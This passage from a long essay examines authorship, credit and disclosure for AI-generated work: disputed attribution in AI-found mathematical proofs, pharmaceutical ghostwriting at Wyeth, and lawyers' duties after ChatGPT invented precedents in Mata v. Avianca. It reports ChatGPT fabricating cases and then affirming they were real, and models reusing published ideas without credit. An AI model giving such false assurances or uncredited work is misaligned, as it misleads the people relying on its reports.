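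Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University who helped draft the declaration, concedes that the idea of an author doesn't logically require a human. On Silicon Reckoner he calls the declaration's position a political statement, partly in answer to mathematicians who hadn't signed because they thought an AI system that produces a valid proof sometimes deserves authorship. He also quotes a fellow drafter who finds it "very clever and extremely political" for OpenAI's staff to take all the responsibility and none of the credit. Harris ran OpenAI's statement through an AI-text detector, which marked the sentence about honest attribution as machine-written, though he has no opinion on the detector's reliability. If the detector was right, OpenAI used its system's words without credit in the passage where it argued for crediting the system's mathematics.

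In a more general reply to the honesty argument, one of Harris's readers argued that credit and blame should fall on the same party, much as Kiermer and colleagues hold. The main reason is that people check their work more carefully when a mistake would damage the same reputation that a success would build. If Astra gets the praise and OpenAI the blame, nobody seems to have that incentive.

But Astra is a product, and people who admire its proofs are admiring something OpenAI sells. In practice the company gets both credit and blame, so "no credit" is a misleading description of its position. The principle works better as an objection to the lack of any named person. When OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in October, it acted as an accountable author should, but no individual mathematician lost standing over the sign error. The "OpenAI" byline in May has the same weakness, although it at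 least gives credit and blame to one party.

### The company, the prompter and the student

In his post, Fortnow considers several possible authors. He thinks the closest precedent for a company byline is the paper that verified the Higgs boson, which has only "ATLAS Collaboration" on its author line and lists nearly three thousand names at the end. If OpenAI published the Erdős paper, he writes, it should list everyone who worked on the model, with at least one corresponding author to handle the legal declarations that journals require.

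This seems a fair way to give credit, but it works less well for accountability. The physicists in ATLAS can pass a question on to the right colleague, whereas someone who prepared training data for a general-purpose model may never have heard of the unit-distance problem. A reader with a question about the proof would need only the corresponding author and perhaps a few of the company's mathematicians.

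Fortnow's answer changes once a company releases its model to the public, because the model has then become a tool. An outsider who uses it to answer an open question, even with a single prompt, should disclose what the model did but needn't add the company as a co-author. Oddly, if OpenAI's staff get a proof from an internal model, they are its authors, but if a customer gets the same proof from the released version with the same prompt, the customer is the sole author. The rule only makes sense if authorship depends on who puts a proof forward and answers for it, and hardly at all on who had the ideas.

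It also treats all prompters alike, although they do very different amounts of work. Sumner chose a famous problem and sent encouragement. Alpöge had wanted to work on the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student, and he says he guided the model to the setting in which the argument worked. To tell such cases apart, Guo (2026) proposes in *Evaluating mathematical merit* that evaluators subtract everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and credit the human input that remains, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or taking responsibility for the mathematics.

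On this test Alpöge has a strong claim and Sumner a very weak one, which seems right. But standard tools keep improving, and an observation that only a specialist could have made in the spring may be routine for a model by the autumn. Evaluators would therefore have to choose a date for the comparison, and mathematicians who published slowly would lose credit for their own work.

Fortnow's best case is a paper you write with a student by email, with no company involved. You both put in equal effort, but then you find out that the student was mostly feeding your emails to ChatGPT and sending back its replies. Fortnow would take the student off the paper, but he says it would feel strange to publish the paper under your name alone.

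Removing the student is easy to justify. Like someone who buys a finished paper, the student presented another source's work as their own, and probably couldn't explain it. The honesty argument also explains why signing alone feels strange, since half the ideas came from somewhere else. Yet if you had typed the same messages into ChatGPT yourself, Fortnow's rule for released models would make you the sole author, with a duty to disclose. The mathematics would be the same, but you wouldn't have thought that a person had understood and checked the other half. Before signing, you would have to recheck every argument you had accepted on the student's word, and then say in the paper where those arguments came from.

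Fortnow also imagines an AI mathematician that takes no prompts, reads papers and occasionally writes its own. He names the person who built it as the author. He leaves open who the author would be if someone merely told an ordinary AI agent to be a research mathematician. Under his rule for released tools, the person who typed that instruction would be the author of everything the agent then proved. Few mathematicians would accept this. A reader of the post added that, according to the Erdős paper, an AI had also generated the prompt, so even the prompter's claim to authorship can be indirect.

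### Why a checked proof can still lack citations

Lean can settle whether a formal proof is correct. The user writes a formal statement of the theorem and a formal proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that the proof establishes the statement from a few accepted axioms. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild of the December proof. The auditors traced the 55,855 definitions and theorems that the result depends on and found no gaps and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Three separate checking programs accepted the proof.

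A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. Matemáticas y sus fronteras notes that, according to Anthropic's own files, no machine checks this, and that a separate document lists small differences between the Lean version and the paper, including an extra factor of two in a final estimate. The auditors therefore read the Lean statement definition by definition. They confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces, where the problem had been open, and not the wider class of Banach spaces, where mathematicians have had counterexamples since the 1980s.

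Lean does not check attribution. A Lean proof consists of definitions, statements and steps, and whether a step is valid does not depend on who or what found it. The kernel would accept the same proof if the accompanying paper had no bibliography.

One of OpenAI's ten August results improves the estimate of how densely balls can fill a space of 1,000 or more dimensions. The proof depends on an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator published in 2016, but the manuscript presented it as original. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that Miller accused OpenAI of effectively plagiarising his research. He called the pattern systematic and said it pointed to research misconduct.

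The complaint about non-sofic groups was milder. The result answers an old question in group theory by exhibiting a group that simpler groups can't approximate in a certain way. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge and colleagues found that its key step combined ideas from two papers, one from 2016 and one from 2019. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit those ideas in the manuscript, but he objected to the announcement, which said that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". OpenAI later changed that wording. A spokesperson told the magazine that the company took responsibility for correctness, was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians, and would make small updates to the paper.

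Even read charitably, OpenAI's promise to answer for correctness did not cover Miller's complaint about the sphere-packing proof. The complaint concerned the other half of the responsibility that the Leiden group assigns to authors, and nobody had shown that the proof was incorrect.

It is harder to say whether a model can plagiarise. After the Erdős result, the mathematician Melanie Wood told reporters that similar ideas in the literature had gone uncredited. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, she says this would be "professional malpractice" if a human who knew those results had done it. Nobody can easily establish whether a model knew them in that sense, because it may have worked out the idea afresh even if the relevant paper was in its training data. András Juhász of Oxford, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), compares this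 to a mathematician who forgets a conversation and later "independently" rediscovers the idea in it. He doesn't excuse the failures of attribution alleged against OpenAI, but he thinks human mathematicians do such things more often than they admit.

The dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, was worse because it involved unpublished work. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the equations can "blow up", with the fluid's speed becoming infinite. In Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI had heard of his progress with Alpöge on a related problem and adopted their method. Bubeck denied this and said that OpenAI had not used the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt its models. Two Spanish researchers, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa,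 had developed the general approach, and RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026) reports that OpenAI amended its announcement to recognise their contribution. The technology site TNW raised the question of whether researchers can safely use a company's AI tools on unpublished work. For now, the answer depends on whether they believe the company, because a Lean certificate can't show whether it used their work.

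The invariant subspace paper shows that an AI system can leave a better record of its influences. It acknowledges that Claude read a construction from one of OpenAI's October results on 5 November, nine days before the proof was complete. Few human mathematicians could date their influences so precisely. Claude's changes can also be identified. OpenAI had tackled an easier problem and separated the blocks of its operator with projections that commute with the operator, whereas Claude joined copies of a single block through small perturbations. This is only one case, from a company with an obvious interest in setting a good example, but it suggests that provenance records could make attribution easier for AI systems than for people.

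A citation can credit a specific idea, but not everyone whose writing trained the model. The Leiden group complains that models often return output without properly citing the work they draw on, and insists that AI may obscure the "collective human labor behind a result" without replacing it. Fortnow wouldn't list the people who wrote the training texts as co-authors even if someone could identify them, because mathematicians credit the work they rely on with citations. That seems right for Miller, who wanted a citation and should have had one. Neither a citation nor a byline is practical for the thousands of textbook writers whose work was used to train the model in ordinary algebra, and human mathematicians don't cite their school textbooks either.

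### Proofs that nobody understands yet

In September, after OpenAI announced that it had many AI-generated results but gave no details, a group called AGMAI asked mathematicians how companies should release them. More than 600 replied. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (29 September 2026) makes recommendations that a plurality of respondents supported. The group would prefer that companies stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use.

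If a mathematician fully understands the paper, AGMAI wants the traditional procedure: post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks. If nobody understands it yet, the company takes on extra duties. It should:

- search the literature and cite whoever first introduced each idea, even if its model found the idea independently;
- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost;
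- put the result in a repository that no AI company controls, with a Lean version where possible;
- explain how it chose the problems and, for large batches, how many comparable ones the model failed to solve;
- help to pay for the work of understanding the proof, with independent non-profit institutions deciding who gets the money.

The rule on citations avoids the question of plagiarism, since the company must cite the earlier paper whether or not the model drew on it. Funding is a new kind of accountability. Authors are traditionally expected to explain their work to readers, and a company that can't do so would pay other people to work out an explanation.

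The Riemann hypothesis proof shows why this might be needed. Rubinstein re-ran the checks on all 175,187 files with no errors, so the theorem is secure. His guide for human readers, which he wrote with the help of three companies' AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and was still unfinished. It reduced the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses but proved none of them outright. Alpöge has said that he presented the argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it. His name is on the proof and he can explain the main idea, but neither he nor anyone else could yet have answered every question about it. By contrast, the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a walkthrough of the construction in the five-page invariant subspace paper within days of its appearance, so readers could at least put questions to him, if not to the author.

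### What ordinary papers disclose

Most mathematics papers don't settle famous problems, and AI use is now common in them too. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) opened every new arXiv submission in classical analysis and representation theory from 14 to 18 September. He then emailed the roughly 300 authors to ask for an AI statement or for comment on the one they had.

| What the paper said about AI | Papers | Share |
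|---|---|---|
| No statement | 85 | 55.9% |
| Used for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |
| Used only for other things, such as language or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| Not used | 6 | 3.9% |
| Total | 152 | 100% |

De Bie thinks the 53 papers probably understate the real use. If every statement was accurate, between 35% and 91% of papers used AI for the mathematics, depending on what the authors who made no statement did. The count covers only one week in two fields, but it shows that disclosure was far from universal even though arXiv, the Leiden group and most publishers had all asked authors to be open or take responsibility. Readers can't infer anything from a missing statement, so De Bie wants authors who used no AI to say so as well.

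He received 33 replies. Several authors promised to add a statement, while others refused to say which model they had used. He advises authors to name the model, the theorem or section it worked on and what it did there, and to disclose any funding or early access from an AI company. Such disclosure would matter for the year's famous proofs, since most of the people who vouch for them work for the companies whose models found them. Springer has told the editors of one journal that it will require AI statements for all new submissions by the end of the year.

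Requiring authors to disclose AI use may not achieve much on its own. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, describes reviewing for SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference that already had such a requirement. He considers the policy too vague to be useful, and authors who broke it were rarely penalized. Of the 42 papers assigned to him, at least 12 were poor and relied heavily on AI. One earned good scores from experts who read its polished opening pages and didn't notice that the later proofs had no substance. Another team admitted that language models had written its entire paper and that no one on the team had read it. They had submitted it to find out whether it would get past human referees, and they planned to use the referees' comments to train their system.

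## Ghostwriting: hidden writers in medicine, law and politics

Long before language models could write papers, academics signed papers that other people had written. Ghostwriting is uncredited writing or analysis published under someone else's name. Medical editors treat it as misconduct, but hardly anyone objects when a president reads a speechwriter's words. The reason for this difference also helps in judging undisclosed AI writing.

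### The Wyeth papers

The American drug company Wyeth sold Prempro, a menopause pill that combines oestrogens with another hormone, a progestin. In 1998 a trial in women with heart disease found that hormone therapy did not benefit their hearts. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a large trial in healthy women, found that it raised the risk of breast cancer and stroke. More than 14,000 people sued Wyeth over breast cancer. The journal PLoS Medicine and The New York Times intervened in the litigation and persuaded the court to unseal about 1,500 documents, which the journal put online in 2009. Fugh-Berman, who first read the documents as a paid expert witness in the case, describes them in *The Haunting of Medical Journals* (2010).

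Wyeth hired several firms to produce articles about its hormone products, and worked most closely with DesignWrite. DesignWrite wrote a first draft, worked Wyeth's comments into a second, and only then sent the text to the academic who was to be its "author". Any comments from the academic went into a third draft. DesignWrite then helped to submit the paper and wrote replies to the journal's reviewers.

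The firm charged $25,000 for each of four reports on a clinical trial of low-dose Prempro. It charged $20,000 for a review article and later raised that price to $25,000. Fugh-Berman found no evidence that anyone paid the academics to sign as authors.

It is less clear how many papers this arrangement produced. In a proposal for further work, DesignWrite reported "over 50 peer-reviewed publications" on these products between 1997 and 2003, along with more than 50 abstracts and posters. This is the firm's own count in a sales document, and some of the publications may have been more honest about authorship than others. Fugh-Berman lists about 25 reviews and commentaries for which the documents contain extensive evidence of ghostwriting, and suspects there were many more. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that 18 journals were involved.

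Wyeth often decided what a paper would argue before choosing its author. Notes from a planning meeting in 2000 list John Eden as the proposed author of a paper questioning whether progestins cause breast cancer. DesignWrite instructed the ghostwriter to discuss why progestins might not be responsible. The paper appeared under Eden's name in 2003, the year after the Women's Health Initiative reported its results.

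The academics didn't all behave alike. When a DesignWrite manager explained the process to Sandra Leiblum, a prospective co-author, by saying "we become your postdocs!", Leiblum asked whether she would be more of an editor than a writer. She then found many factual errors in the outline and refused to sign until DesignWrite had made her numerous changes. Another academic tried and failed to have the ghostwriter named as a co-author. When asked whether Wyeth could reuse old papers, a Wyeth employee replied that the company could give new authors the ghostwriter's original draft to modify, since Wyeth owned it.

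In 2001 Wyeth paid $413,140.60 for an expert meeting and a journal supplement on hormones and breast health. The supplement, which went to 128,000 physicians, thanked Wyeth for an "unrestricted educational grant" but didn't mention DesignWrite or that Wyeth's marketing staff had commented on the drafts. A physician who read the acknowledgement carefully would still have believed that the named doctors had written the articles.

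Fugh-Berman thinks marketing in respected journals almost certainly helped spread hormone therapy among millions of women with no medical need for it. The documents support this indirectly, because they show what Wyeth intended and how widely it distributed the articles, but not how many prescriptions followed.

### How common are ghost and honorary authors?

Researchers distinguish ghost authors, who contributed substantially to a paper but aren't named on it, from honorary authors, who are named but contributed too little. An older survey covered 809 articles in six medical journals and asked each article's corresponding author who had done the work. *Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials* reports that the survey found ghost authors in 13% of articles, and calls this an underestimate because people may not want to admit to having one. *Transgression in scientific communication*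 reports that 19% had honorary authors, 11% had ghost authors and 2% had both, apparently from the same survey.

Comparing documents gives much higher figures than surveying people. The study of industry trials checked trial protocols against the published papers to find people who had worked on a trial but weren't named. According to *Ghostwriters in the scientific world*, it found ghost authors in about 75% of trials. But its definition covers any unnamed person who contributed substantially to the research or the writing, including statisticians as well as marketing writers. The same review cites six surveys whose estimates of possible ghostwriting range from 0.9% to 24.1%.

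Estimates of honorary authorship depend just as much on how the question is asked. *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences* pooled 19 surveys, all of low methodological quality. When asked whether a recent paper of theirs had an honorary co-author, 26% of researchers said yes. Only 18% did when the survey first referred them to the ICMJE criteria for authorship. The figure was 51% when researchers listed what each co-author had done and the surveyors applied the criteria. Researchers seem to excuse their own colleagues for what they would generally consider a breach.

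Ghost authors are rarer outside medicine, but honorary authors are not. *And the credit goes to …* examined 1,878 papers by social scientists and found ghost authors in about 3% and honorary authors in about 43%.

### Naming the writer and the funder

Few people in medical publishing want to ban professional writers. Woolley, Wager and colleagues, who are medical writers themselves, argue in *What Should Be Done To Tackle Ghostwriting in the Medical Literature?* (2009) that ghostwriting means failing to disclose the writer. They consider a disclosed writer a legitimate contributor if the paper's authors control the work. The Good Publication Practice guidelines for company-sponsored research take the same view.

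The current version of *Good Publication Practice (GPP) Guidelines for Company-Sponsored Biomedical Research* dates from 2022, and Springer Health+'s *How to Publish Research* sets out its requirements step by step. The authors must disclose the medical writer's name, qualifications, affiliation and source of funding. Anyone who meets the ICMJE authorship criteria, including a hired writer, must be on the byline. The writer may not start even an outline until the authors have given directions, and shouldn't do the final check of the data unless they are an author. The sponsor may review drafts for accuracy, regulatory compliance and intellectual property, but people in commercial jobs should not review or approve the paper. Authors and sponsors should also keep the drafts, comments and approvals in auditable form.

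These rules reverse Wyeth's procedure, in which DesignWrite drafted first, Wyeth's marketing department commented, and the academic came last. Naming DesignWrite at the bottom of the page would have warned readers, but the company would still have selected the evidence. Under the guidelines, the academic has to decide what the paper will argue before the writer begins, so the byline reflects the academic's own judgement.

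The guidelines have no penalties of their own and were written mostly by the people they regulate. The 2015 version, *Good Publication Practice for Communicating Company-Sponsored Medical Research* (Battisti, Wager and colleagues), drew comments from 94 reviewers. Of these, 41 worked for agencies or as freelance writers, 34 for drug, device or similar companies, and only eight as editors, academics or researchers. In an earlier survey of nearly 500 publishing professionals, more than 90% said they routinely consulted the guidelines. That's encouraging, but people who hide their writers are unlikely to say so in a survey.

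### Ghostwriting that people accept

*Medical Ghost-Writing* distinguishes medical ghostwriting from the ghostwriting of political speeches, autobiographies and fiction. It notes that an advertisement carries the manufacturer's name, while a ghostwritten medical article doesn't. Most listeners know that politicians employ speechwriters. When a finance minister promises to cut a tax, voters want to know whether the minister will do it, and the promise binds the minister no matter who wrote it. The speechwriter also works for the minister and, as everyone would expect, wants the speech to succeed.

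Some people who represent themselves in court, known as pro se litigants, pay a lawyer to draft documents that they file under their own names. Lawyers have argued about whether this help must be disclosed. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 07-446, *Undisclosed Legal Assistance to Pro Se Litigants* (2007), concluded that the lawyer need not disclose it. It replaced a 1978 opinion under which the court had to be told at least that a lawyer had helped.

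The main objection was that judges read the filings of unrepresented people more leniently, so a hidden lawyer could win an unfair advantage. The ABA answered that good help would be obvious from the document, so the judge would have no need to be lenient, and bad help would bring no advantage. It concluded that the lawyer's involvement was "not material to the merits of the litigation". The ABA added that a lawyer who says nothing to the court has told it nothing false, and that the duty of confidentiality may forbid the lawyer to speak. In its view, whether the silence was dishonest depended on "whether the court would be misled".

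The opinion applies only where no local law or court rule requires disclosure, and not everyone accepted its reasoning. New York Legal Ethics' *Ethics of Ghost Lawyering* describes a 1987 opinion in which the New York City bar said ghostwritten filings should carry the words "Prepared by Counsel". Its committee worried that opponents and judges would do extra work to protect a litigant who didn't need protecting.

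The ABA's answer was reasonable in 2007, when a polished filing usually meant that a lawyer had written it. Now that a litigant can get one from a chatbot, a judge can no longer tell from the quality alone who helped. The opinion also leaves a gap in accountability, because court rules make whoever signs a filing responsible for it, and the ABA held that the hidden lawyer takes on no such duty. A litigant who signs a frivolous claim must answer for it even if the lawyer drafted it.

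### What readers rely on

Readers need disclosure when they rely on the named person having done the work, or when the hidden writer has an interest they would want to know about. These two conditions separate the ghostwriting scandals from the accepted cases.

| Case | Does the reader rely on the named person having done the work? | Is there a hidden interest? |
|---|---|---|
| Wyeth's review articles | Yes, for weighing the evidence | Yes, selling the drug |
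| A paper with an honorary author | Yes | Usually not |
| A speech by the minister's own speechwriter | No | No |
| A speech that a lobbyist wrote for the minister | No | Yes |
| A lawyer's draft for a self-represented litigant | Disputed | No, the lawyer acts for the litigant |

"The work" here means whatever part the reader is relying on. *Ghostwriting* (PLoS Medicine Editors, 2009) says readers assume that the academics named on a paper used their own expertise to carry it out and write it up. For most readers the expertise matters more than the prose. A cardiologist who works out what the trials show and pays someone to phrase it well hasn't misled readers about the medicine. A student who works out the ideas for an essay and pays someone to phrase them has misled the teacher, who is also grading the phrasing.

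On this reading, the ABA and the New York City bar disagree mostly about the factual question of whether judges rely on the belief that a litigant had no help. A survey of judges might do more to settle the dispute than another ethics opinion.

### Undisclosed AI drafting

If a researcher writes a paper and a chatbot corrects the English, readers lose nothing by not knowing, unless the journal's rules promise that they will be told. But suppose a cardiologist asks a model for a review of a drug class, checks every sentence and reference, and signs it. Even if every statement is true, the model chose which trials to include, and readers mainly want the cardiologist to make that choice. Checking a draft is a poor way to find what is missing from it. Leiblum caught the slant in DesignWrite's outline because she already had a view of the subject. The guidelines' rule about order would help here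 too. If the cardiologist decides on the evidence and the argument before asking for a draft, the review reflects the cardiologist's own judgement more than an approved draft would.

Conflicts of interest are usually milder with AI, since a general-purpose chatbot isn't made to sell a particular drug. But its maker has products, competitors and views on regulation, and a company can instruct a model to favour its own goods. If a drug company offered doctors a free writing assistant that favoured its drugs, the doctors might pass on its marketing without knowing it. Such a tool could reach many doctors at once, whereas Wyeth had to recruit its authors one at a time. Readers could allow for the bias only if the authors named the tool, rather than just saying they "used AI". For the same reason, the guidelines ask authors to disclose a writer's affiliation and funding as well as the help itself.

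It would also be harder to prove what had happened. The public knows about Wyeth because staff at Wyeth and DesignWrite wrote to each other, and a court could order the companies to hand over the correspondence. A conversation with a chatbot leaves comparable evidence only if somebody keeps the log.

Kretschmer, who wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements about AI use, puts one at the top of his own essay. He says that he used GPT-5.6 Sol to find and check facts, search for legal precedents, recall words from their definitions and help with the bibliography, and that all the writing is human. From this, a reader can tell what the model could have got wrong and who formed the opinions.

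### Buying a proof and prompting for one

The problem is harder in mathematics, because the hidden work may be the whole discovery. Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *A new type of paper mill*, imagines a firm that trains one system to pick important open questions and another to attack them. The firm keeps the small share it can solve, has software check the proofs, and sells the finished papers to mathematicians, who sign them. Unlike existing paper mills, which sell mostly fake research, it would sell correct theorems. Some of the experts he asked at two events thought this plausible within a few years and couldn't think of a way for journals to detect it. Reviewers don't check whether the person submitting a paper bought it, and AI detectors don't help if the buyer rewrites the text.

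The mathematician Giovanni Mongardi drew a broader conclusion in a comment on the post, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon. Everyone condemns someone who buys a finished paper, even if the buyer then rewrites it and learns its content. Some people accept it when someone gives a known question to a language model, understands the answer and writes it up. Mongardi argues that nobody could tell the buyer from the language model user, so nobody can claim to be the author of a theorem in a world where AI proves them.

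He is right about the evidence. The two papers could be identical, and so could the two signers' answers at a seminar. Both signers also mislead readers in the same way if they don't disclose how their papers were written, so anyone who condemns a signer for hiding that they bought a paper should also condemn one for hiding that they prompted an AI to write it.

Requiring disclosure would affect AI-generated proofs and bought proofs differently. A mathematician can respectably write in a paper, "A language model found this proof, and I have checked it." Admitting that the proof came from a firm would defeat the purpose of buying it, because the firm sells the appearance of having found it. A buyer could lie and claim to have prompted a model, but would then get only the credit that prompting and checking deserve. If mathematicians keep that credit modest, few people will pay much to get it.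 For disclosure to work, hiring committees therefore have to read the statements and give less credit for prompted results.

Mongardi's argument also concerns credit for discovery and leaves accountability mostly unaffected. Both people in his example understand the proof well enough to explain a step to a reader or correct a mistake. That is enough for a journal that mainly needs someone to answer for the theorem, but a committee deciding who is a gifted mathematician would learn very little from it.

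### How many papers disclose it

Readers can rely on disclosure statements only if authors write them, and until recently almost none did. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, studied 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025. About 70% of the journals had a policy on AI writing, and nearly all of these policies allowed it if authors disclosed it. AI-written text grew just as fast in journals with a policy as in those without. The researchers then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for a statement about AI help with writing, and 76 had one.

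Disclosure of AI use became more common, rising from 0.01% of papers to 0.43% in the two years to the first quarter of 2025. He and Bu estimate that in that quarter about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it, which implies signs of AI in roughly 17% of papers. Two-thirds of the 76 disclosures came from journals with a policy. Since about 70% of all journals had one, the policies don't seem to have prompted many disclosures.

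Other estimates are of similar size. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) cites research that found AI-modified text in 17.5% of computer science papers and 5% of mathematics papers on arXiv in 2024, and signs of language models in at least 13.5% of that year's abstracts in PubMed, the medical database. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that by March 2025 a detector flagged 11.2% of articles in the journal JAMA Network Open. The journal requires disclosure of AI use, but only a few of the flagged articles had disclosed it.

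These numbers don't show how many papers have an AI ghostwriter in the sense that matters to readers. He and Bu's method estimates the share for a whole group of papers and can't distinguish polished grammar from a drafted argument. It may also count formulaic technical prose, or the English of non-native speakers, as AI-written. Detectors can also miss AI use. The one used on JAMA Network Open flagged only 40% of the papers whose authors admitted using a language model, either because it missed the text or because there was too little of it to count. Before language models became popular, it had also flagged up to 2.2% of articles in some months. Some journals collect the statement on AI use through the submission system or a cover letter, where readers never see it.

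All these figures stop in 2024 or the first half of 2025, and habits have probably changed since. In De Bie's count of mathematics preprints from September 2026, about 40% disclosed some use of AI. That is far above 0.43%, though mathematicians may be unusually forthcoming, and most of the disclosures concerned the proofs rather than the prose.

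## Law firms: fabricated citations and the duty to supervise

Estimates of how much AI writing there is in journals rarely show which papers contain it. Judges can identify AI use in a filing more easily, because a language model asked for legal precedents may invent a few, and an opposing lawyer who looks one up will find that it doesn't exist. Judges have been punishing lawyers for invented citations since 2023. They had no special rules for AI at first, but lawyers already had detailed rules about delegating work to other people.

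### The rules for outside help

US states regulate their own lawyers, and most base their ethics rules on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Rule 5.1 covers supervision of other lawyers, and Rule 5.3 covers supervision of nonlawyers such as paralegals, including those outside the firm's own staff. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 5.3* (2015), for example, applies to any nonlawyer "employed or retained by or associated with" a lawyer. Managers must make reasonable efforts to put safeguards in place across the firm. A lawyer who directly supervises a nonlawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the nonlawyer's conduct is compatible with the lawyer's own obligations.

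Supervisors aren't responsible for everything a helper does, though. Under the American Bar Association's *Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance* (2022), a lawyer is responsible for a nonlawyer's misconduct if the lawyer ordered it or knowingly ratified it. A manager or direct supervisor is also responsible if they learned of the misconduct in time to limit the damage and failed to act. If a well-supervised paralegal makes up a case without the lawyer's knowledge, this part of the rule doesn't make the lawyer responsible for it.

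The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 08-451* (2008) applies both rules to outsourcing, from a local photocopy shop to foreign lawyers drafting motion papers for US lawsuits. The association's ethics committee saw nothing unethical in these arrangements as long as the lawyer remains ultimately responsible for competent work. It also said that lawyers owe at least as much care in supervising outsiders as in supervising colleagues.

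The committee advised lawyers to consider checking a provider's references and background, interviewing its main lawyers, and asking an agency how it hires. For sensitive work, they might also check the security of the provider's premises and computer network, and how it disposes of its rubbish. When hiring foreign lawyers, they should find out whether the country trains its lawyers rigorously and disciplines them effectively. If not, they may still use the provider but must scrutinise its work more closely, perhaps treating its lawyers as nonlawyers.

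What a lawyer must tell the client depends on how closely the lawyer controls the helper. A client who hires a firm implicitly agrees that its staff will see the file, and the committee had earlier extended this to temporary lawyers under close supervision. An outside provider is usually less closely supervised, so the lawyer needs the client's informed consent before sharing any confidential information with it. The committee also strongly advised written confidentiality agreements and told lawyers to check that the provider wasn't working for the client's opponents on the same matter.

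A lawyer who passes the provider's charge on to the client as an expense may add a reasonable share of overheads and supervision, but no profit unless the client has agreed to it.

### What carries over to generative AI

In July 2024 the same committee issued Formal Opinion 512, on generative AI. It reused much of its advice on outsourcing.

| Duty | Outside provider (Opinion 08-451) | Generative AI (Opinion 512) |
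|---|---|---|
| Checking the provider | Check references, background and security | Understand what the tool can and can't do, and check the vendor's security and confidentiality terms |
| Checking the work | Oversee the project adequately | Verify the output, to a degree that depends on the tool and the task |
| Confidentiality | Get informed consent before sharing protected information | Get informed consent before entering client information into a tool that learns from what users enter |
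| Telling the client | Make appropriate disclosures about the use of outsiders | Tell the client if they ask, if their contract requires it, or if the output will influence a significant decision |
| Billing | Charge expenses at cost, plus overheads and supervision | Charge for time actually spent, and normally not for learning to use the tool |

Under the billing rule, a lawyer who spends 15 minutes giving a tool the facts for a pleading may charge for those 15 minutes and for the time spent reviewing the draft, but not for the hours that drafting it by hand would have taken.

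Lawyers have a narrower duty to tell clients about AI use than about outsourcing. A lawyer usually needn't mention using a chatbot to tidy the wording of a routine letter unless the client asks, but must say so when relying on AI to predict how a trial will go and recommending a settlement on that basis. The committee reasoned that clients would want to know whether the lawyer is exercising independent judgement or deferring to a tool. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce gave a similar answer about using AI to assess a claim's prospects.

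The confidentiality rule is also narrower for AI than for outsourcing. When outsourcing, a lawyer needs consent to send protected information to anyone the firm doesn't effectively control. With AI, the committee was mainly worried about tools that learn from a client's information and might reveal it to someone else. For those tools, it required the client's consent and held that a standard clause in the engagement letter wasn't enough.

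Clients who consult chatbots themselves may have to disclose those conversations to an opponent. A federal court in New York has ruled that conversations with chatbots, unlike those with a lawyer, are not privileged, according to i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026). A careful lawyer would warn clients about this risk at the first meeting. The ruling doesn't necessarily mean that a lawyer's own use of a confidential service is unprotected.

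The advice about opponents hardly applies to AI. A lawyer can avoid a document-review company that works for the other side, but a few companies make most of the leading AI models, so the other side may well use the same one. The lawyer can only insist that the vendor keep customers' data separate.

### Mata v. Avianca: signing without checking

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted precedents showing that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. Schwartz's firm had limited access to federal cases in its research database, so he used ChatGPT, which made up some precedents. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing.

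In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge Castel (2023) listed junior lawyers, law students, contract lawyers and databases as proper sources of help, and wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool. But the lawyers still had to make sure their filings were accurate. He fined LoDuca, Schwartz and their firm $5,000 jointly and ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented opinion.

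Because Castel had raised the question of sanctions himself, he had to find bad faith, not just poor and sloppy research, to impose them. LoDuca had signed without reading any of the cited cases, trusting a colleague of more than 25 years. Schwartz had looked for one of the cases, failed to find it, and told nobody. Both men stood by the citations after Avianca's lawyers reported that they couldn't find the cases. If they had admitted the problem promptly, Castel wrote, the record "would look quite different".

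Schwartz produced screenshots of ChatGPT responses stating that the cases were real. They didn't help him, because he first presented them as evidence that ChatGPT had misled him and later as confirmation of what he had already suspected.

Castel could penalize the lawyers and their firm under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure without relying on the supervision rules. Under Rule 11, a lawyer's signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry into the law, no matter who or what wrote the text. A court can penalize a lawyer who signs without making that inquiry. The firm normally shares the penalty, and Castel saw no exceptional circumstances to excuse this firm.

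### Ayinde v Haringey: "the AI did it" as a partial excuse

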